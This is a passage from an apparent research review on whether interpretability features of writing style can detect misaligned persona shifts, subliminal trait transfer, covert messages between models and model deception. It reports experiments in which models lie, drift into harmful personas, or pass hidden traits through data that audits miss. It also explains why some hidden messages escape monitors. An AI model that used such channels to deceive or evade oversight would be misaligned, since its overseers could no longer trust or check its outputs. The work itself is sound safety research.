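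Even before anyone read the labels, the measurement made changes in function-word use hard to detect. The test prompts are the same for both models, so a feature that detects "but" fires on the same words in each. Its average activation would barely change even if one model had started using "but" twice as often in its replies. Measuring at the last token before the reply has the same weakness. To detect a change in how often a model uses a word, an evaluator has to average activations over the text the model writes.

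Vetter and colleagues partly checked the features they had passed over. In three of the models, they steered 50 random features from the same group of shifted features. They recorded each feature's highest *misalignment rate*, the share of answers that a judge found both coherent and clearly misaligned. The table gives the averages.

| Model | Chosen by label | Drawn at random |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 4.63% | 0.06% |
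| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.22% | 0.06% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 3.28% | 0.20% |

The labels were therefore a good guide to which features cause misalignment, and the researchers probably did not miss many strong causes among the other features. But the judge rated alignment and coherence, not voice. If a random feature had made the model stiffly formal, the experiment would have recorded no effect. Steering one feature at a time could also miss a habit that depends on a group of features, as parts of speech do.

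### Features of form that survived the selection

A few features connected to function words were still selected. The explanation for feature 11668 in Gemma 3 27B begins with "high-frequency function words framing general statements". Steering with it produced misaligned answers up to 8.75% of the time. Suppressing it in the model trained on bad medical advice cut the misalignment rate from 35% to 7.5%. The feature promotes words such as "immoral", "slavery" and "humiliation", and its title is "Taboo Content Framing". These probably helped it get noticed. A feature that fired on the same passages but promoted bland words could easily have been left out.

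The explanation for feature 84570 in Gemma 2 9B also mentions constructions heavy in function words, along with intensifiers and quantifiers. Steering with the feature produced a misalignment rate of 15%, but suppressing it after training on bad medical advice lowered the rate only from 27.5% to 24.6%. It ranked 196th among the rises for medical advice and was outside the top 200 for the other two fields.

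One of the largest effects came from a feature labeled "polite uncertainty markers", which bad training had weakened. Strengthening it in the same Gemma 2 model reduced the misalignment rate from 27.5% to 1.25%. This could mean that a polite, cautious voice brings back the values that usually accompany it. Or the extra hedging could have made bad advice sound too mild for the judge to count it as misaligned. Deciding between these explanations would require checking the advice itself.

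Vetter and colleagues also searched a million web documents, spread evenly over 24 topics, for those that activate 23 of the features that cause misalignment. The top documents for features about villains and domination concentrated on a few topics. Those for sarcasm features varied widely in topic and genre but shared an ironic or mocking manner, and for some features no topic accounted for more than 10% of the top 1,000. A score that rewards a shared subject would therefore tend to favor the villain features, although both kinds can cause misalignment. How often a feature fired did not predict its effect either (correlation 0.17, not significant), so a frequency filter would not have helped.

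### Evidence for a stable fingerprint

The main evidence against using function words to detect a change of persona comes from *LLMpedia* (Saeed and Razniewski, 2026). They had language models write encyclopedia articles from memory under three editorial personas: scientific-neutral, left-leaning and conservative. For GPT-5-mini and Llama-3.3-70B, the function words in different personas' articles on the same subject had an average cosine similarity between 0.96 and 0.98. They conclude that a persona changes a model's choice of content and its register but not its "stylometric fingerprint".

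The content words did change with the persona. In articles about Dutch colonization, the left-leaning persona used words such as "exploitation" and "plunder" about 5.6 more times per 1,000 words than the conservative one. Topical features would probably detect this shift, which function-word counts might well miss.

But the cosines are weak evidence that the function words stayed the same. Saeed and Razniewski calculated them from counts of 100 function words and do not mention standardising the rates, so a few very common words would dominate the result. They also give no cosine for two different models, or for two articles by the same persona, so readers cannot tell whether 0.97 is high.

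Chance matters too, because GPT-5-mini's articles average only about 800 words. Suppose two articles have exactly the same underlying habits, and each word's count follows a Poisson distribution with mean *m*ᵢ. The expected cosine is then roughly

$$\frac{\sum_i m_i^2}{\sum_i m_i^2 + \sum_i m_i}$$

If "the" averages 50 uses, "of" 30, "and" 25, "in" 20, "to" and "a" 15 each, and the other 94 words 1.5 each, this comes to about 0.945. These averages are invented but plausible for 800 words. Tripling the rate of one of the 94 rarer words in one article would lower the figure by only 0.001. The reported values are higher than 0.945, perhaps because the same model wrote both articles on the same subject. They show no sign of a difference, but a moderate one would not have been visible.

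A standardised measure such as Burrows's Delta would give the rarer words the same weight as the common ones. Single articles are too short for it, so the evaluator could pool each persona's articles. The evaluator could then check whether two personas of one model are further apart than two halves of one persona's articles, and compare both distances with the distance between models.

Delta might still confirm the original conclusion. In additional tests on quantum physics and the manga series *One Piece*, Saeed and Razniewski counted hedging words such as "perhaps", "may" and "might" per 1,000 words, a measure that avoids the problem with cosines. The neutral persona was instructed to acknowledge uncertainty, but no difference in hedging between the personas was significant after a strict correction for multiple tests.

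The type of persona probably matters more than the measure. These three personas all write encyclopedia articles and differ mainly in what they emphasise. *Back in Style* (2026) tested personas whose descriptions prescribe habits of speech, such as frequent hedging. Most models changed their habits accordingly, with GPT-5-mini showing the largest gain, but Google's Gemini and Gemma models barely changed. So GPT-5-mini's fingerprint can change, although it was stable in *LLMpedia*. A detector based on style may therefore work for some model families but not others.

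### Drift during long conversations

A persona can also change without any new training or instruction. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, measured this without an SAE. They had three open-weight models play 275 characters, from editors to ghosts, and recorded each model's average activations over its replies. The *Assistant Axis* is the difference between the model's usual activations and the average over the characters:

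$$\mathbf{v} = \bar{\mathbf{a}}_{\text{Assistant}} - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbf{r}_k$$

Here **r**ₖ is the average for one character and *K* is the number of characters that the model fully adopted. The dot product of a reply's average activations with **v** measures how close the model is to its usual persona as a helpful assistant. This method doesn't require choosing features by label, and because it averages over whole replies, the axis can capture a style that no particular word triggers.

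Lu and colleagues then ran simulated conversations of up to 15 turns. The models stayed close to the Assistant when helping with code or writing, but moved away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. The user's latest message predicted the next reply's position on the axis well (R² between 0.53 and 0.77) but predicted the change from the previous reply poorly (0.10). Some of what looks like gradual drift may therefore be a direct response to the latest message.

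The axis mixes voice with values. Requests for a particular authorial voice and emotional disclosures both moved models away from the Assistant. Steering Llama and Gemma strongly away from it made them write mystical, theatrical prose. The "angel" and "demon" roles are about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers. Across all the roles tested, a reply's position correlated at 0.39 to 0.52 with the rate of harmful answers on the next turn, which accounts for 15% to 27% of the variation. Harmful answers were very rare at the Assistant end, so the axis is a better indicator of safety than of danger.

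The axis can still be useful for prevention. Lu and colleagues stopped the activations from falling below a typical value on the axis, which reduced harmful answers to persona-based jailbreaks by nearly 60% without lowering performance on four benchmarks of instruction-following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. These benchmarks do not measure whether the limit also worsens responses to harmless requests to write in character.

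Models can also drift from an assigned persona back toward their default manner. In *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* (2026), models told to be sarcastic or cold did this over long conversations. The sarcastic persona became less hostile, especially in the DeepSeek and GPT models, and the cold one became warmer in all three models. A detector that only measures distance from the default would score this as an improvement, although the model is losing the persona it was supposed to keep. The evaluator therefore needs a sample of the intended persona for comparison.

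Some measures of drift leave out style on purpose. *SPASM* (2026) repeatedly asks a simulated person about their concerns, emotions and motivations, and calculates how far the embedding of each answer has moved from that of the first:

$$\text{Drift}_t = d_{\cos}\left(\text{emb}(r_t), \text{emb}(r_0)\right)$$

The aim is to track psychological change rather than "surface-level lexical variation", which is reasonable for a study of motives. But if a simulated teenager kept the same worries but began to write like a customer-service agent, the score might hardly change, because embeddings capture only part of a text's style.

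### Separating voice from values

An evaluator could test for changes in voice and changes in values separately by adapting the grid of matched texts to vary voice and values instead of form and topic. The model would answer the same questions under four sets of instructions, each combining a plain or sarcastic voice with sound or harmful values. The evaluator would then use each feature's average activation over the replies in each set to calculate how strongly it responds to voice and to values.

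A feature for sarcasm should respond mainly to voice. A feature specific to a villain persona might respond strongly, but only when the voice and the advice both change, so the evaluator should also compare the effect of harmful advice in the two voices. Running the same calculation on function-word counts would show whether the SAE features add anything to counting.

Features of form can also help a detector interpret content. "Sure, drive home after six beers, what could go wrong?" is a warning, but its topic and most of its content words would fit a sincere recommendation. A detector that used only topical features could confuse the two, and a sarcasm feature would help it tell them apart.

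The same feature would be a poor detector of harmful advice by itself. Suppose that 1,000 conversations include 50 in which the user asked for sarcasm and another 5 in which the model became both sarcastic and harmful. A perfect sarcasm feature would flag all 55, of which only 5 (9%) would be harmful. It would also miss every case of harmful advice in the model's ordinary voice. It makes sense to use features of form to find conversations in which the speaker seems to have changed, and then to check what the model is recommending.

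The case for keeping distributed style features is strong, because a search that did not use labels found features for sarcasm and understatement, and these features affected the model's behavior. The case for single-word detectors is much weaker, because the two surviving features with function words in their explanations also involve framing, and the searches did not measure how often the models used each word in their replies. An evaluator could easily measure this by counting function words in replies from models trained on good and bad advice, before looking at any features.

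## Testing whether features of form reveal hidden signals in text

A change in a model's use of function words could mean that its persona has changed or that the text contains hidden information. A *watermark* is a pattern that a developer adds so that anyone with the right key can trace the text to its source. In *subliminal learning*, a model acquires a trait from training data that seems unrelated to it, usually without anyone intending this. A *covert message* is ordinary-looking text in which one model hides information for another to decode. Watermarks are the easiest of these to detect, because their designers know what to look for.

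### A watermark read from SAE features

*SAEMARK* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) presents a watermark that a detector reads from SAE features. A secret key determines a target score for each sentence. The language model writes up to 50 candidate sentences, and the system keeps the one whose SAE feature score is closest to the target. The detector recalculates the scores and compares them with the targets.

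To score a sentence, the system runs it through a second model and that model's SAE. If *f*ₜ,ᵢ is the activation of feature *i* at token *t*, and *S* is the set of features that are strongest at one or more tokens, the score is

$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_{t} \sum_{i \in S} f_{t,i}}{\sum_{t} \sum_{i} f_{t,i}}$$

The detector measures the share of all feature activity that comes from a sentence's leading features. In ordinary text, this share averages 0.142, with a standard deviation of 0.029. With a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of texts without a watermark, the detector found 99.8% of the watermarked English texts, which had ten units of at most 20 tokens each. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that very short outputs, such as answers to multiple-choice questions, leave too little room for a watermark.

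Before choosing *S*, Yu and colleagues excluded "background" features that fire regardless of content, such as those for punctuation or basic grammar. Without this mask, the AUC fell from almost 1.0 to 0.85. The mask makes sense for a watermark because a feature that leads in nearly every sentence does little to distinguish candidates. But they did not test the masked features by themselves, so the result leaves open whether features of form can carry a signal.

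The masked features also affect the score, because the denominator includes them. If the features in *S* contribute 14 units of activity, the masked features 40 and all others 46, the score is 14/100, or 0.14. Doubling the activity of the masked features lowers the score to 14/140, or 0.10, a drop of more than one standard deviation. Some distributed style features are probably in *S* too, since Yu and colleagues give "technical writing" and "narrative voice" as examples of what an SAE can pick out.

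*SAEMARK* shows that a detector can read a statistical signal from features, but not that an evaluator without the key could find an unknown watermark by browsing them.

### Traits passed on through unrelated data

Cloud, Le and colleagues first described subliminal learning in 2025. They instructed a *teacher* model to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. After filtering out anything that referred to the trait, they trained a *student*, a copy of the same model without the instruction, on the lists. The student chose owls as its favorite animal 48 percentage points more often than before, according to Gisler, He and Qiu (2026), in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*. Teachers trained to be broadly misaligned also passed on their misalignment through numbers.

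Lists of numbers have little style in the usual sense, so Gisler and colleagues tested ordinary prose. They wrote 1,000 sentences on subjects such as microscopes and software updates, then told GPT-4.1 nano to love a particular animal and had it paraphrase the sentences faithfully. They trained one student copy of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of these paraphrases and another on paraphrases from a teacher without the instruction. In a second experiment, the original sentences were hostile to the animal ("Dolphins are vicious bullies"). The table gives the difference, in percentage points, in how often the two students named the animal as their favorite.

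| Animal | Unrelated sentences | Sentences attacking the animal |
|---|---|---|
| Dolphin | +19.1 | +18.1 |
| Eagle | +11.1 | +12.8 |
| Owl | +3.6 (not significant) | Not tested |
| Elephant | +2.6 | Not tested |
| Wolf | +2.1 | Not tested |

Filtering did not prevent this. The researchers used a language model to score every paraphrase for fidelity and discarded those scoring 0.95 or less. For the unrelated sentences, they also removed any paraphrase that contained a word from a list for the animal, which for dolphins included "sea", "swim" and "fin". A second, stronger judge rejected only about 2% of the accepted paraphrases. The researchers inspected the rejected ones by hand and found no systematic drift in meaning. They did not have people check the rest, so nobody has shown that a careful human reader would miss the signal in prose, although this seems likely.

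The evidence that inspection fails is stronger for number lists. Hadley and Gultepe (2026) report in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* that language-model judges in the original study could not identify the trait, and neither could models given hundreds or thousands of examples in their prompt.

### When the transfer happens

Transfer is most reliable when teacher and student start from the same model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation. The instruction to love an animal changes the teacher's activations much as steering with a single vector would, and the student learns a similar vector. The vector has an obvious effect on talk about animals, but its effect on numbers is arbitrary and differs between models. Steering Qwen with its own vectors made Qwen better at predicting its own number lists,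 but steering OLMo with OLMo's vectors made OLMo worse at predicting Qwen's lists.

*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026), however, cites research in which traits passed between different models when the teacher answered a broad range of questions. Gisler and colleagues point out that in an earlier cross-model study, associations with the trait remained in the text after filtering. Topical features might have detected those associations.

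The effect is fragile even between copies of one model. Nief, Fu and colleagues (*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, 2026) trained a Qwen student on numbers from a teacher model that favored wolves. The student named wolves in 50.4% of answers when tested with the system prompt from its training, but in only 12.9% with an empty one (the untrained model's rate was 8.9%). They used *low-rank adaptation* (LoRA), which freezes a model's weights and trains a small correction to them. When they trained all the weights, the effect disappeared, and Blank and colleagues found the same in three models. The paraphrase experiment used OpenAI's training service, whose method is not public, so it is unclear whether these limits apply to that experiment.

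### Whether the signal lies in style

If the paraphrases preserve the meaning, only the wording can carry the trait. The signal is then a matter of form in a broad sense, but it might consist of scattered word choices with no pattern that a person would recognise, rather than the regular habits that make up a style. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites earlier evidence for this, in which transfer depended on a few *divergence tokens*, found at the rare positions where teachers with different traits would predict different tokens. Excluding these from training mostly removed the effect. Nobody has tested whether the same is true of paraphrases.

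Hadley and Gultepe argue that the link between trait and text is essentially noise. When they added random noise to the weights of both teacher and student, transfer became 1.9 times as strong in Gemma and 1.3 times as strong in Llama, whereas a meaningful link should have weakened. If they are right, a teacher that loves tigers and one that loves lions need not write similar lists, so there would be no general "big cat" style to find.

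*A balloon effect* (Kim and Choi, 2026) found more regularity. The researchers had teachers write lists of numbers, symbols or code, and looked for characters that a teacher with a trait used more often than a neutral one. A difference counted only if it appeared in two separate sets of 12,288 answers per teacher. At least one character passed in 84 of 96 combinations of trait and format for Qwen, and in 47 of 96 for Llama. The numbers the teachers wrote also tended to be higher for larger and faster animals, which noise alone can't easily explain. But when the researchers trained the trait into the teacher instead of instructing it, no character passed in any of 144 combinations.

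The student learns mainly from something other than these visible differences. One restriction on what the teachers could write left 81% of the difference in character frequencies between a raven-loving teacher and a snail-loving one, but it reduced the transfer to a quarter of its original level. Making the two teachers' numbers equally large on average did not affect the transfer. An unusual frequency can therefore be a warning sign, but correcting it would not make the data safe.

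SAE features might not help much, because they are computed from activations. Hadley and Gultepe ran the untrained model on 512 lists from a steered teacher and 512 neutral ones, and found no trace of the animal in the difference between the average activations. A feature for owls would presumably not activate on these lists. Gradients, which show how training on the lists would change the model, pointed towards the animal, though less clearly in Llama and not at all when the teacher's trait came from an instruction. The researchers looked only for the animal, so they could have missed a difference in features of form.

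### Clues in the paraphrases

Gisler and colleagues published lists of the words most over-represented in the trait teachers' paraphrases but ran no significance tests on them. The top word for the dolphin teacher is "your", which it used 21 times, against 2 for the neutral teacher. If both teachers were equally likely to use the word, a split this uneven would occur about once in 15,000 tries. But "your" is the most extreme of thousands of words, and each original sentence contributed about ten paraphrases, so two or three sentences could account for all 21 uses.

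The lists rank words by ratio, which hides changes in common words. Every word on the dolphin list is at least four times as frequent in the trait paraphrases. If "the" had risen from 50 to 55 uses per 1,000 words, its ratio would be only 1.1.

Teachers with a trait may also write in a different register from the neutral teacher. The paper prints 33 paraphrases of unrelated sentences that the second judge rejected. Four of them open with "Sure!" or "Certainly!", and all four come from teachers with a trait. This may only mean that an enthusiastic instruction makes a model chattier, since the neutral teacher had no instruction. A better control would be a teacher with the same instruction about a different animal.

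### How much text a small change requires

Suppose an evaluator wants to notice that the rate of "the" has risen from 50 to 55 per 1,000 words. If the evaluator already knows the normal rate *p* and each word is an independent draw, a rise of *d* reaches *z* standard errors when the number of words is

$$n = \frac{z^2\, p(1-p)}{d^2} = \frac{3^2 \times 0.05 \times 0.95}{0.005^2} \approx 17{,}100$$

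With this much text, the expected count equals the threshold, so the evaluator would catch the change only about half the time. Catching it 90% of the time would take about 36,000 words, or more if uses of the word cluster.

A single 200-word reply provides almost no evidence of the change. It would contain about 11 uses of "the" instead of 10, while chance alone typically moves the count by 3. The evaluator would have to pool 86 such replies to reach 17,100 words, assuming every reply has the higher rate. If only one reply in ten does, the average rises by a tenth as much and the evaluator needs a hundred times as much text, or 1.7 million words.

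Combining evidence from several words reduces the amount of text needed. If 30 independent words all shift in frequency by an equally noticeable amount, in directions the evaluator knows in advance, about 570 words of text are enough to detect the signal. *SAEMARK* needs about 200 tokens because the system selects every sentence to match a target available to the detector. If an unmarked sentence has a 20% chance of landing close to its target, ten in a row will do so about once in ten million texts.

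Monitoring many sources creates false alarms. Suppose an evaluator checks 17,100 words from each of 10,000 accounts, and the rate of "the" has risen in ten of them. A threshold of three standard errors would flag about five of the ten, along with 13 normal accounts. Checking 50 function words instead of one would produce nearly 700 false alarms. To reduce the expected number to one, the evaluator would need a threshold of about 4.6 standard errors and 40,000 words per account. *STEGOGUARD-LM* (2026) similarly argues that alerts from a hidden-message detector are useful only if the false-alarm rate is low compared with how common the messages are.

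The paraphrase data may be large enough to test function words. At about 13 words each, 10,000 paraphrases contain 130,000 words. A rise in a function word's frequency from 50 to 55 per thousand words between two sets of this size would be 5.7 standard errors if all the paraphrases were independent, but only 1.8 if the ten versions of each sentence gave no more information than one. Because both teachers paraphrased the same originals, the evaluator could compare them sentence by sentence, and could also apply Burrows's Delta to the pooled text. Running the paraphrases through an SAE would then show whether any features of form separate the teachers better than word counts do.

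### Messages between models

*Steganography* means hiding a message in something that looks ordinary. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (2026) reports that language models show early signs of this ability and that there is no general method for detecting it. Current checks mostly test whether a text looks odd to another model. Features of form could support such checks if hiding a message makes the prose slightly unnatural.

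Detectors can also be trained on known methods of hiding messages in text, but *STEGOGUARD-LM* notes that they lose accuracy on text from unfamiliar sources. The hiding methods are improving too. *A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography* (Yan, Chu and colleagues, 2026) counts 148 of them and 60 countermeasures, and describes a shift towards methods with provable security.

In the ideal case, text with a hidden message has exactly the same statistical distribution as text without one. Function-word rates and any features that an SAE computes from the finished text then also have the same distribution, so no amount of text would reveal the message through them. The decision-theoretic paper proposes looking at the text's consequences instead. If a text helps one model with a task much more than it helps another that cannot decode it, the difference is evidence of a message.

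### What features of form could expose

Some traits also pass from teacher to student without leaving an obvious mark on the text. In *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, Madl (2026) trained students on a teacher that agreed with users' false claims. The training loss excluded words that signal agreement or correction, but the students still acquired about 63% of the teacher's effect, and four audits failed to detect the trait.

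Methods that use the model itself can find signals that inspection misses. Hu and colleagues replace the system prompt with trainable vectors, adjust them until the model predicts the suspect data well, and ask the same model to express the vectors in words. On number lists, 18 of 20 attempts named the right animal. GPT-5.4-mini, which saw examples from the data and proposed prompts, never did. In *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) train copies of a model on several datasets from one teacher and look for the weight change most consistent across them. This recovered animal preferences without any label for the trait.

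| Signal | Could features of form expose it? | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Watermark designed around SAE features | Yes, with the key | Shown, though the mask excludes punctuation and basic grammar from the leading features |
| Trait from an instruction, in numbers or symbols | Sometimes | Character counts show differences; nobody has tested features of form |
| Trait in faithful paraphrases | Possibly, with tens of thousands of words | Transfer shown; no test of function-word rates |
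| Trait trained into the teacher, in numbers or symbols | Probably not | No character frequency stood out in 144 combinations |
| Covert message that makes prose unnatural | Yes, in principle | Detectors exist but generalise poorly |
| Covert message with the same distribution as normal text | No, and neither could topical features | Follows from the definition |

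## Testing whether features of form reveal deception

Unlike a covert message, which contains hidden information that some readers can decode, a lie leaves the information out, so a detector has to rely on side effects of lying in the wording or in the model's activations. Psychologists have used computers to look for such effects in people's language since the 1970s, and several of the cues they count are function words.

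### Function words in human lies

For *Lying Words* (2003), Newman, Pennebaker and colleagues collected 568 true and false statements from 287 students. In three studies, students gave their real view on abortion and also argued for the opposite view as if they held it. In the fourth, they described people they liked and disliked, sometimes truthfully and sometimes not. In the fifth, half the students took a dollar from a book, and all the students denied taking it.

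The researchers removed word categories tied to a subject, such as death or religion, and used a program to count words in the remaining 29. They expected liars to avoid "I" and "my", which mark a statement as one's own. They also expected liars to use fewer *exclusive words*, such as "but", "except" and "without", because separating what happened from what didn't takes mental effort that a liar needs for the story.

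They classified the statements in each study using a formula fitted to the other four. The table also gives the effect size, Cohen's *d*, which is the difference between the averages for true and false statements, measured in standard deviations. A positive number means the words were more common in true statements.

| Study | Accuracy (chance is 50%) | *d*, first-person singular | *d*, exclusive words |
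|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion, on video | 59% | 0.31 | 0.40 |
| Abortion, typed | 59% | 0.85 | 1.23 |
| Abortion, handwritten | 67% | 0.75 | 0.91 |
| Friends, on video | 53% | −0.02 | 0.02 |
| Mock theft, on video | 48% | −0.24 | 0.30 |

The formula beat chance only on abortion, so it may have learned how people write when they argue against their own view on that subject. The study's main accuracy figures, 67% for abortion and 61% overall, come from a formula fitted to all five studies, including the statements it then classified. Human judges classified 52% of the abortion statements correctly, little better than chance.

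Later results were weaker. *Are Computers Effective Lie Detectors?* (Hauch, Blandón-Gitlin and colleagues, 2015) combined 44 studies that had used software to count such cues. Hauch's dissertation, *Meta-analyses on the detection of deception with linguistic and verbal content cues* (2015), includes the same analysis and gives an average effect of 0.24 for exclusive words, less than half of the 0.54 in *Lying Words*. For first-person pronouns, the effect was 0.14 with one extreme result removed, and for the singular forms alone it was not significant.

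The effect for all pronouns together was only 0.06 and also not significant. One reason may be that liars used slightly *more* second- and third-person pronouns, so a count of all pronouns combines opposite effects. Most of the effects also varied with the situation, including the type of event and how motivated the speaker was.

Most of this research compares true statements with wholly invented ones, but real lies are often true in most of their details. In *When lies are mostly truthful*, Loconte and Kleinberg (2025) had 1,042 people write a true account of an event in their lives and a version altered to gain some advantage, for example by exaggerating the damage from a car accident. On average, the writers marked about a third of the altered version as false.

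Personal pronouns were more common in the true versions (*d* = 0.21), as were pronouns of all kinds (*d* = 0.14). The difference seems to come mainly from references to other people. "She", "he" and related words had an effect of 0.23, while a separate count of "I" and "we" words showed no significant difference. Some writers may have left people out of the false version, a change of content that also affects function words. Words such as "but", "not", "if" and "or" were slightly more common in the false versions (*d* = 0.14), the reverse of what *Lying Words* found for a similar category.

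A classifier that used counts of word categories was right 58% of the time. A fine-tuned Llama-3-8B given the full text did best, at 64%.

### What an effect of 0.2 means for one text

Suppose that pronoun rates follow a bell curve among both true and false texts, with the same spread, and that the averages differ by *d* = 0.2. The best cutoff is halfway between the two averages, and the share of texts it classifies correctly is

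$$\Phi\left(\frac{d}{2}\right) = \Phi(0.1) \approx 54\%$$

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a bell curve that lies below *x* standard deviations. Even an unusual text is weak evidence. If a text is as likely to be false as true beforehand, and its pronoun rate is two standard deviations below the cutoff, the probability that it is false rises only to

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-2 \times 0.2}} \approx 60\%$$

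Pooling texts helps, as it does in stylometry. If an evaluator averages *k* independent texts that are either all true or all false, the effect grows to *d*√*k*. Reaching 95% accuracy takes about 270 texts, or nearly 40,000 words at the length of the statements Loconte and Kleinberg collected. An evaluator could gather that much text from a model and learn that its replies differ between two conditions, but not which reply contains a lie.

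### Doubts about any general cue

In *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?*, Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger (2025) doubt that text contains a general sign of lying. They asked people to argue for a statement, and counted the argument as deceptive if it contradicted the writer's own belief, whether or not the statement was true. In all three of their collections, two in German and one in English, the usual cues had negligible correlations with deception, and classifiers performed near chance.

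Some cues reached statistical significance in other English datasets, but the effects were small and the cues varied by dataset. Velutharambath and colleagues therefore attribute earlier successes largely to how researchers collected their data. Some collections of hotel reviews, for instance, take the true reviews from real customers and the false ones from people hired to write them. A classifier could do well on these by learning how the two groups of writers differ.

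The study's task may have hidden some cues, since everyone had to write an argument for an assigned claim. That left less room for personal stories, where "I", "she" and "but" would probably vary most. The results are strong evidence against a universal cue to deception, but a cue could still work in one narrow setting.

Recent language models detect deception about as accurately as people do. Markowitz and Levine (2026), in *Theory-Guided Deception Detection*, had four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, judge whether 700 human statements from five datasets were deceptive. The models were right 54.6% of the time unaided and 54.5% when they could consult the literature on one of seven theories of deception. People average about 54%, according to a meta-analysis that Hauch cites.

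### Whether language models have a lying style

The explanations for these human cues involve guilt, distance and mental effort. A language model's lies might have none of these causes, so they could have a different style from human lies or no distinctive style.

Schuster, Shah and colleagues argued in *The Limitations of Stylometry for Detecting Machine-Generated Fake News* (2019) that false machine-written text has no distinctive style that separates it from true machine-written text. They tested Grover, a model trained to write news, with a classifier built from the same model. The classifier could detect a single machine-written sentence in a human article with high accuracy. But when Grover answered questions about news stories, the classifier could tell its true answers from its false ones only 71% of the time. In a second test, the researchers reversed statements in human-written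 articles by adding or deleting words such as "not". The classifier was right 53% of the time with two changes per article, and 65% with six or ten.

They concluded that language models write in a consistent style whatever the motive, so stylometry can identify the source of a text but not a falsehood in it. Yet Grover had no motive to deceive in either test. In the first, it answered questions and people then sorted the answers into true and false. In the second, the false statements were small edits to human prose. The experiments show that errors and edits are hard to detect from style, but they did not test a model that has the truth in its instructions and a reason to conceal it.

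*RogueAI* (Candussio, Ballarin and colleagues, 2026) tested that case with GPT-4.1, a model from 2025. Visitors to an Italian science festival questioned two copies of the model about a fictional crime. One copy was instructed to answer truthfully, and the other was allowed to deceive. Each visitor could ask each copy up to four questions and then had to pick the deceiver.

Players correctly told the deceptive copy from the truthful one in 56.6% of 415 games. A simple classifier was right 75.6% of the time using only the average length of each copy's answers and its use of hedging words, question marks and ellipses. The deceiver hedged in 29.8% of its answers, compared with 16.6% for the truthful copy, and replied with questions three times as often. Candussio and colleagues describe the best clues as "stylistic rather than propositional". Players most often asked both copies nearly the same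 questions, and some also tested facts or made accusations, but none of these tactics improved their results.

This is good evidence against the claim that models always write the same way whatever the motive. It is weaker evidence that lying has its own style, because the classifier identified a role rather than individual lies. The deceiver could also tell the truth at any point, and nobody marked which answers were false. The two copies had different instructions and backstories, and there were only three scenarios, so the classifier could have learned how GPT-4.1 plays these particular suspects. A fairer comparison would add a third copy with the guilty backstory and an instruction to be honest.

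Hedging is another reason for caution, because Hauch found that words such as "perhaps" were slightly more common in people's *true* statements (an effect of 0.13). An evaluator can't assume that a human cue applies to a model, or that hedging means the same thing in different models. A monitor that treated hedges as suspicious would also flag a model that was honestly unsure.

### When features labelled "deception" stay silent

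If lying changes how a model writes, some SAE features should track that change. In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) searched for such features by their labels. They gave 38 models the transcript of a game based on *Secret Hitler*, in which players belong to secret teams. The model is the hidden leader of one team, and the other players demand to know which side it is on. An honest answer would probably lose the game. Every model lied at least once, although the number of trials per model ranged from 2 to 30.

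The researchers then examined features whose automatic labels mention dishonesty in a Gemma model. The features labelled "deception and betrayal", "deception and manipulation" and "falsehoods in political speech" were inactive during most of the lies. Only "secrecy in interactions" fired reliably. In Llama 3.3 70B, they turned more than 100 deception-related features up and down, and the model still lied about its team. Adjusting a banana feature the same way could stop the model from mentioning bananas, so steering worked for at least one topic.

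In a second experiment, DeLeeuw and colleagues chose features without using labels. They gave a Llama model 149 prompts that invited it to trade on inside information, and sorted the responses into those that made the trade, those that found a trade but did not make it, and refusals. They then ranked all the features by the difference in average activation between the responses that made the trade and the refusals. In two-dimensional plots of the activations, these two groups formed partly separate clusters. They conclude that labelled features miss strategic dishonesty, while unlabelled activations, taken together, contain useful information about it.

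The undercount hypothesis could explain this contrast, though there are other explanations. Lying might activate features for evasive or overconfident phrasing that have bad labels or low scores, so a search by label would miss them.

The labels may be accurate but irrelevant to whether the model is lying. The label "deception and betrayal", for example, may come from stories about betrayal, in which case the feature tracks deception as a subject. When Llama falsely claimed "I am a Snail" in one version of the game, it was lying, but its text wasn't about deception. Bluffing is also a normal move in this kind of game, so the model may represent it as play.

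The signal could also be spread over many features, as parts of speech are. Turning one feature down would then have little effect, and even a perfect labelling method would not label any single feature "deception". A fairer score for features of form would not fix this, because features would still be scored one at a time.

A simpler explanation for the insider-trading result is that the two groups of responses differ in topic, format and whether the model refuses. The four features that DeLeeuw and colleagues list as most discriminative are labelled "Quantity fields in structured data", "Securities market regulation", "Financial trading transactions" and "Trade execution code patterns". One would expect these to differ between a response that places an order and one that declines. The groups also aren't defined by lying, since a model can make an illegal trade and admit it openly, and a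 refusal is not an honest version of the same response.

The results therefore fit the undercount hypothesis but don't support it over the alternatives. The failure and the success come from different tasks, and the features behind the success had clear labels, mostly about finance, so a metric that favors topics would have kept them. A proper test would compare honest and deceptive answers to the same question, with the matched-text controls used to measure the undercount, and then check whether the metric rejected the features that separate the answers.

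### A case where the labels worked

In *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models*, Lim, Leow and Chia (2026) had more success with labelled features. A *transcoder* is like an SAE but learns to reproduce what one component of a layer computes, so researchers can trace how features in one layer affect those in the next. They gave Qwen3-4B a secret word, told it to keep the word hidden, using varied wording, and then asked for the word. Starting from prompt words such as "private" and "hidden", they followed the connections to features labelled with ideas such as negation, concealment and secrecy, and kept 112 that could change the outcome.

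Steering against the ten most common of these features made the model reveal the word every time it would otherwise have concealed it. Steering against just two of them, "Obscuring information" and "secrets/confidentiality", also worked every time, compared with 46% for other pairs from the ten. Steering in the opposite direction made the model conceal the word in only 21% of the cases where it would have revealed it, and made it reveal the word in half of the cases where it would have concealed it.

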